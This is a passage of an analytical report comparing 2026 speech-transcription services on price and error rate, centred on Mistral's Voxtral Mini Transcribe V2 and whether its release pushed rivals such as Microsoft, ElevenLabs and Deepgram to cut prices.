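Mistral's main claim was about price and accuracy together. One way to test it is to rule out any service that is both more expensive and less accurate than another, since buyers have no reason to choose it on those two grounds. The remaining services form what economists call a Pareto frontier. The term also appears in the industry's marketing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* uses it for accuracy and speed.

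On the Artificial Analysis figures for English, four of the seven services in the price table are on the frontier:

- Whisper Large v3 Turbo on Groq, with a 4.6% error rate at $0.67 per 1,000 minutes
- Universal, with 3.8% at $2.50
- V2, with 3.6% at $3.00
- Scribe v2, with 2.2% at $3.67

Universal is cheaper and more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini Transcribe and Nova-3, which rules out all three.

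V2 is on the frontier, but so are three others, so being there doesn't mean it has the best price-performance on the market. Its place also depends on a lead of only 0.2 points over Universal. If the two are really equally accurate, Universal is the better buy.

The 2025 version of Voxtral Mini is an even closer competitor. Its weights are public, and in November DeepInfra charged $1.00 per 1,000 minutes to run it, with an error rate of 3.8%. A buyer with short English recordings and no need for speaker labels would pay three times as much for V2 and might not notice any difference in the transcripts.

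Which services are on the frontier also depends on the test. In Omi Health's medical consultations, Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than V2 and it costs less, so V2 is not on the frontier there. Mistral's multilingual results favor V2. If V2 matches Scribe v2 in French or German, as Mistral claimed, a buyer can rule out Scribe v2 in those languages.

### What an error costs

The frontier doesn't tell a buyer which of the remaining services to choose. For that, the buyer needs to put a price on errors:

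total cost = price of transcription + number of errors × cost of each error

For an hour of continuous English speech (about 9,000 words), V2 costs four cents less than Scribe v2 but makes 126 more errors. That is a saving of about $0.0003 per additional error, so Scribe v2 is cheaper overall if an error costs more than that.

The break-even point is very low. If a person who earns $20 an hour takes five seconds to fix an error, the correction costs about $0.028, nearly 90 times as much. The table below includes that case and one in which an error costs $0.001.

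| Service | Price per hour | Errors per hour | Total at $0.001 per error | Total at $0.028 per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo on Groq | $0.04 | 414 | $0.45 | $11.63 |
| Voxtral Mini (2025) on DeepInfra | $0.06 | 342 | $0.40 | $9.64 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | $0.15 | 342 | $0.49 | $9.73 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.18 | 324 | $0.50 | $9.25 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $0.22 | 198 | $0.42 | $5.76 |

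V2 doesn't have the lowest total in either case, and it wouldn't at any other cost per error. It beats Universal only if each error costs more than about $0.0017, because it costs three cents more and makes only 18 fewer errors. But Scribe v2 beats V2 whenever an error costs more than $0.0003. A buyer willing to pay extra for V2's accuracy would therefore do better to pay slightly more for Scribe v2.

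The result holds up fairly well even if the inputs are wrong. If a small customer pays ElevenLabs $0.48 an hour, the highest rate in the October guide, the break-even point rises to $0.0024, which is still less than the cost of half a second of the editor's time. If instead only one error in 20 is worth fixing, the break-even point for those errors is about $0.006, or the cost of just over a second. Recordings with long silences have fewer words and so fewer errors, but halving the amount of speech in an hour only doubles the break-even point.

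It doesn't hold for languages in which V2 is as accurate as Scribe v2, because the cheaper service is then the better value whatever an error costs.

### Transcripts that nobody corrects

The calculation assumes that every error has a cost, but often an error has none. Someone searching an archive for "school budget" will find the right meeting if the service gets the phrase right once, and a hearing on the subject will mention it many times. A program that summarises meetings can often work out what a misspelled word should have been.

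On release day, a Hacker News user asked for the cheapest practical way to transcribe ten years of monthly government hearings. Another user estimated about $20 with V2, assuming one hour per hearing; the exact figure for those 120 hours is $21.60. Scribe v2 would have cost $26.40 at $0.22 an hour, or about $49 on the Creator plan with extra hours, and would have made roughly 15,000 fewer errors. If nobody will read most of the transcripts, those errors matter very little and it makes sense to choose the cheaper service.

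But a buyer who doesn't mind errors could also consider cheaper services. Whisper on Groq would transcribe the same hearings for about $5, but it doesn't label the speakers as V2 does. Those labels are useful when the reader wants to know which official made a promise.

The cost of correcting a transcript can depend on the length of the recording as well as the number of errors. To be sure of catching every mistake in a court transcript, someone has to listen to the whole recording, which costs at least $20 per hour of audio at the wage above, even if the transcript is perfect. The difference between V2 and Scribe v2 is then a smaller share of the total cost, though Scribe v2 is still cheaper overall.

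## How competition in transcription changed after the release

Accurate transcription became much cheaper in 2026, but there is no public evidence that Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 caused any rival to change its price. The biggest price drop came from Microsoft, which in September began selling a model that cost 44% less than V2 and made 44% fewer errors in English. Mistral, however, charged more for V2's successors than it had for V2.

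### The argument that Mistral would force prices down

If a company sells accurate transcription for $0.003 a minute, it is tempting to conclude that everyone else will have to charge less. The argument goes like this:

1. Buyers choose a service by comparing prices and error rates.
2. Switching from one service to another is easy.
3. A service that costs more without being more accurate must therefore cut its price or lose its customers.
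4. V2 was cheaper than equally accurate rivals, so its release forced them to cut.

The claim that V2 was cheaper was doubtful from the start, because AssemblyAI's Universal was about as accurate in English and probably already cost less. The rest of the argument is worth testing separately, because it would apply to any cheap and accurate service, including Microsoft's.

### Prices and error rates since February

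The error rates and most of the prices below come from the leaderboard Artificial Analysis published on 24 November. "By" before a date means it is uncertain when the service or price started.

| When (2026) | Service | Price per hour | AA-WER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 February | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.18 | 3.6 |
| By June | Scribe v2, after a price cut | $0.22 | 2.2 |
| By 3 September | OpenAI GPT Transcribe | $0.27 | 3.3 |
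| By 3 September | Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | $0.30 | 2.6 |
| 3 September | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 | 2.0 |
| 18 September | Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | $0.10 | 2.3 |
| 20 October | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.21 | 2.2 |
| 20 October | Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | $0.24 | 2.1 |
| By mid-November | ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | $0.20 | 1.9 |
| By 24 November | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | $0.21 | 2.5 |

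MAI-Transcribe-2's price of $0.10 an hour was 72% less than the $0.36 Microsoft charges for its previous model, MAI-Transcribe-1.5. Its speed factor of 341.6 is more than three times V2's. Microsoft AI described the price as "a limited-time offer until the end of the year". On 3 December it released a successor in preview at the same price, and the announcement, Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), gives no end date. The low price will probably last into 2027, but buyers can't be sure of it.

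SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, charged the same $0.10 as Microsoft. Its *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) describes the new model as twice as accurate as version 1.0 "at the same price", so SpaceXAI seems to have set that price before version 2.0 came out.

By 24 November, seven services on the leaderboard were both cheaper and more accurate in English than V2. Four were clearly more accurate: MAI-Transcribe-2, Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, and preview models from Alibaba (1.7% at $0.17 an hour) and China Telecom (2.0% at $0.09). The other three, Gladia's Solaria-3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, led V2 by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is too little to be sure they are more accurate.

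### What buyers compare

Buyers appear to consider more than price and error rate, because similarly accurate services charge very different prices. Eight services on the November leaderboard have error rates of 2.2% or less, and their prices range from $1.51 per 1,000 minutes for China Telecom's model to $5.83 for one from Zoom.

The price spread is even wider for a single model. Groq sells Whisper Large v3 Turbo for $0.67 per 1,000 minutes, while Telnyx sells it for $15.00, with a higher error rate and less than a tenth of the speed. These list prices don't show how many people pay them. Telnyx is a communications company, though, so some of its customers presumably already run calls through its network and would have to do extra work to use a separate transcription service.

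Accuracy across languages is another reason to pay more. Mistral's February claim was strongest there, but Mistral no longer has an advantage over Microsoft. In October, Mistral tested seven models on 45 languages using FLEURS. When the models had to detect the language themselves, Mistral's best transcription model, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, had an average error rate of 4.1%. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, which costs less than half as much, had the same rate. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 had 4.6% and Scribe v2 had 4.9%.

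Mistral's new models beat MAI-Transcribe-2 at labelling speakers in the October chart, but only by about two points. Microsoft says MAI-Transcribe-2.5 puts 66% fewer words under the wrong speaker in complex meetings than its predecessor. Nobody has published a direct comparison between it and Voxtral 3. KIberblick's *Microsoft transkribiert für 10 Cent pro Stunde* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, points out that Mistral compared itself only with the older Microsoft model and that Microsoft left Mistral out of its comparison.

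Microsoft also raised the number of key terms a customer can send with a recording from 200 to 10,000, while V2 accepts up to 100. A hospital could send its whole list of medicines to Microsoft's model but would have to pick the most important ones for V2.

### European hosting and data retention

Some buyers care more about where their recordings are sent than about eight cents an hour. Mistral is based in Paris and advertises an "EU-hosted API", which seems like a clear advantage for a European hospital or government office.

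Mistral's standard API address is not tied to any location. To keep processing in the EU, customers have to use a separate address, for which Mistral charges 1.1 times the list price. The documentation mentions this surcharge for per-token prices, so it may not apply to audio. If it does, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 costs about $0.23 an hour in the EU. Even for customers who use the EU address, Mistral may process billing data and usage statistics elsewhere.

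Mistral keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. Paying customers can apply for zero retention, and Mistral decides case by case.

Its rivals offer similar protections:

- Microsoft sells MAI-Transcribe-2.5 in three European regions, and according to KIberblick, its speech service stores and processes audio in the region the customer picks.
- ElevenLabs offered EU data residency and a zero-retention mode for Scribe v2 Realtime before V2 existed, as Holguin (2025), in *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime, its latest ultra-low-latency speech-to-text model*, reported.
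- Deepgram is working towards running its models on laptops with no network connection at all, according to Faye (2026), in *Deepgram targets voice AI on air-gapped laptops*.

Mistral's remaining advantage is that it is a European company, not just one with European servers. That matters to buyers who want a supplier outside the reach of American law, and they won't leave for Microsoft at any price. But they were never likely to choose ElevenLabs or Deepgram either, so Mistral's prices put little pressure on those companies in this part of the market.

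### Buying from a cloud company

Microsoft sells its model through its cloud platform, Azure. In *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, Google announced its model as part of the Gemini API and its platform for business agents. A company that already uses one of these clouds can add transcription to its existing contract.

KIberblick advises German companies to settle the data-processing agreement and the legal basis, and to consult the works council if necessary, before sending recordings of customers or employees to any transcription service. Using an existing supplier often saves work because some of that paperwork is already in place.

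When MAI-Transcribe-2 came out, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) argued that bundling makes it harder for small speech companies to charge a premium. That seems right when the cloud company's transcription is also cheap and accurate, as Microsoft's is. Google charges $0.30 an hour, so its customers pay for the convenience of bundling.

### How easy it is to switch

A programmer can switch transcription services in minutes. LiteLLM's *ElevenLabs* guide describes a software library that sends recordings to many companies' models with the same command, so the programmer only has to change the model's name and the key. OpenRouter's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe* listing offers Mistral's model in much the same way, at V2's price of $0.003 a minute.

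A common command works best for plain text. Services differ in how they accept key terms, label speakers and report times, so programs that use those features need more changes. Buyers should also test the new service on their own recordings, and may have to repeat the legal checks. Switching is therefore easy for a hobbyist who transcribes podcasts, but an insurer with a million customer calls would take much longer.

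Easy switching is also a disadvantage for Mistral. When it deprecated V2, it gave every customer a reason to edit the model name in their code. Switching to Mistral's replacement raises the bill by a sixth, while moving to MAI-Transcribe-2 would cut it by almost half.

The number of customers V2 had is unknown. OpenRouter's listing shows 2.33 million tokens processed in a week. If a token there is an 80-millisecond slice of audio, as it is inside Mistral's newer models, this comes to about 52 hours of recordings. If it is a piece of text, the total is closer to 200 hours. Either way, sales through OpenRouter were worth less than $40 a week. Most customers presumably went to Mistral directly, so this is weak evidence of total sales, but it doesn't suggest that many developers quickly switched to V2 through OpenRouter, the easiest route.

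### ElevenLabs' price cut

The best candidate for a response to V2 is a price cut by ElevenLabs. Mulliner, in *We’ve lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go*, announced that Scribe v2 would fall from $0.40 to $0.22 for customers on the Starter plan, a 45% reduction. (The post gives these as prices per 1,000 tokens, but they match ElevenLabs' hourly rates.)

ElevenLabs probably made the cut between 26 February and June, within about four months of V2's release. The post shows no date, but a third-party guide still listed the old monthly plan prices on 26 February, and Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026), from June, describes a single rate for customers on every plan.

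The timing fits a response to Mistral, but other details fit less well. ElevenLabs cut its price only to $0.22, still above V2's $0.18. It had already offered $0.22 on its largest self-service plan in October 2025, so the change extended an existing rate to smaller customers. At the same time, it cut text-to-speech prices by up to 55% and voice-agent prices by up to 20%, and V2 offers neither. In its post, ElevenLabs describes the change as a way to make voice systems cheaper to build and names no competitor.

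Mistral could have had some influence through its wider product range, which has included a text-to-speech model since 23 March, according to its changelog. But ElevenLabs also competes with OpenAI, Google and many smaller companies, and any of them could have had as much influence.

The price cut doesn't look like a response to financial trouble. ElevenLabs had recently passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue when Stripe, which handles its payments, announced the new pay-as-you-go billing. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) put the figure at $600 million in July. By 25 November it was $700 million, and the company was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, according to *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

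These figures cover the whole company, so transcription could be losing money while the rest grows. In September ElevenLabs (2026) credited much of its growth to businesses adopting its voice agents, which hold spoken conversations with customers, but it did not report transcription revenue separately.

In February, Mistral had advertised transcription at one-fifth of ElevenLabs' price. By mid-November, ElevenLabs had cut the price of Scribe v2 again, to $0.20 an hour, and was charging the same for the more accurate Scribe v3. This was a cent less than the price of Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3.

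### What other rivals did

Inworld, which sells AI models to makers of consumer apps, announced price cuts in June. It priced speech-to-text at "about $0.15 per hour" and said the cuts were meant to make consumer AI affordable. The announcement also covered language models and computing power, so V2 probably did not cause the cuts.

Microsoft attributed its $0.10 price to its model's speed and efficiency. In its September announcement, it named products from Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs as the competitors to beat, but none from Mistral.

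OpenAI and AssemblyAI mainly improved accuracy. OpenAI's GPT Transcribe makes fewer errors than GPT-4o Transcribe and costs 25% less, but it still costs 50% more than V2. AssemblyAI charges $0.21 an hour for each of its three newest models, whose error rates fall from 3.1% for the oldest to 2.5% for the newest. This is a form of price competition, since buyers get more accuracy for the same money.

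Deepgram is the hardest case to reconcile with the argument. In November it charged $4.30 per 1,000 minutes for Nova-3, 43% more than V2's price, and Nova-3 had a higher error rate. Nova-3 was very fast, which may have justified the price for some customers. A week after V2 came out, Deepgram announced in *New Default Concurrency Limits* (2026) that customers could run up to three times as many streaming requests at once. The notice covers streaming, text-to-speech and voice agents, and does not mention a price change.

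In October Deepgram (2026) announced that it was buying Daily, which makes Pipecat, free software for building voice agents. Mehta (2026), in *Why Deepgram’s acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal*, described this as a strategy of "owning an infrastructure layer", in contrast to ElevenLabs, which had built good models and then hired large sales teams. The purchase may bring Deepgram customers, but it won't lock them in, because an independent foundation will look after Pipecat and Deepgram's rivals have seats on its steering committee (Dina, 2026, *‘Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental’*).

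Prices for live transcription held up better than prices for recordings. Four weeks after launching its $0.10 batch model, Microsoft priced the streaming version at $0.54 an hour. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026), this suggested that the market was not yet in a pure price war. Mistral raised its own streaming price by a third in October, from $0.006 to $0.008 a minute. ElevenLabs was the exception. Artificial Analysis listed its streaming price at $0.39 an hour on 1 October, and the company's price page listed $0.22 in mid-November. Meta entered the live transcription market in September with a model trained on more than 70 languages (Stasimioti, *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*, 2026).

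Companies rarely credit a competitor when they cut prices, so their silence doesn't prove that V2 had no effect. Better evidence would be a price cut limited to batch transcription shortly after 4 February, or an executive's explanation of such a cut. Neither has been found. If V2 did add to the pressure on prices, it was one of several cheap services that did.

### Mistral's higher price

In the summer, Mistral's *Pricing* page still listed V2 at $0.003 a minute. In October, Mistral priced Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 at $0.0035, 17% more than V2, and Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 at $0.004, the same price as the 2025 version of Voxtral Small.

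Mistral's technical post of 1 December lists the Mini model at $0.003. The price is $0.0035 in the October announcement, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and KIberblick's article of 7 December, which cites Mistral's current price page. The lower figure is probably either V2's price, left in by mistake, or a rounded number.

An hour of continuous English speech costs three cents more to transcribe with the new Mini model than with V2, but the transcript should have about 126 fewer errors. The new models also cover 53 languages instead of 13 and are much better at labelling speakers.

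Mini and Small are slower than V2, with speed factors of 83.1 and 48.5 compared with its 105.1. According to Mistral's December post, Mini handles recordings of up to 60 minutes, while V2 accepts three hours, so a customer with long hearings might have to split them. Small is only 0.1 points more accurate than Mini in English, too little to justify the extra half-cent per ten minutes on accuracy alone.

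Mistral raised its price six weeks after Microsoft began selling a cheaper model that was at least as accurate in English. This suggests that transcription companies don't have to cut their prices when a rival undercuts them, though Mistral may have lost customers because of the increase, which outsiders can't check.

Mistral seems to have moved its low-price strategy to voice agents. It charges $0.04 a minute for an agent that listens, generates a reply with the Mistral Small 4 language model and speaks it. ElevenLabs lists its agents at $0.08 a minute. An hour of conversation brings Mistral $2.40, more than 11 times what it gets for transcribing an hour of audio. Deepgram and ElevenLabs are competing for the same business, and a company that earns its money from voice agents can afford to sell transcription cheaply.

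### The limit set by free models

Free downloadable models limit what other transcription services can charge. Anyone with suitable computers can sell access to such a model, so competition between hosting companies keeps its price fairly close to the cost of running it. DeepInfra, for example, runs the 2025 Voxtral Mini for six cents an hour. On its *Voxtral-Mini-3B-2507* page, DeepInfra also promises not to keep the recordings.

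For a buyer who cares only about price and errors, a closed service has to avoid enough errors to cover its higher price. For continuous English speech, with DeepInfra's service as the starting point, the comparison looks like this:

| Service | Extra price per hour | Errors avoided per hour | Worth paying if an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.04 | 162 | $0.0002 |
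| Scribe v3 | $0.14 | 171 | $0.0008 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.15 | 144 | $0.0010 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.12 | 18 | $0.0067 |

V2's successor is much easier to justify than V2 was, and MAI-Transcribe-2 is worth the extra four cents for almost anyone producing transcripts for people to read.

The limit is looser for buyers who need more than plain text. The free 2025 model supports fewer languages than V2, and a company running it on its own machines has to pay for hardware and someone to maintain it. The 2025 model was also on sale at a similar price well before V2 came out, so ElevenLabs, Deepgram and other rivals had already had months to decide how much more their customers would pay.
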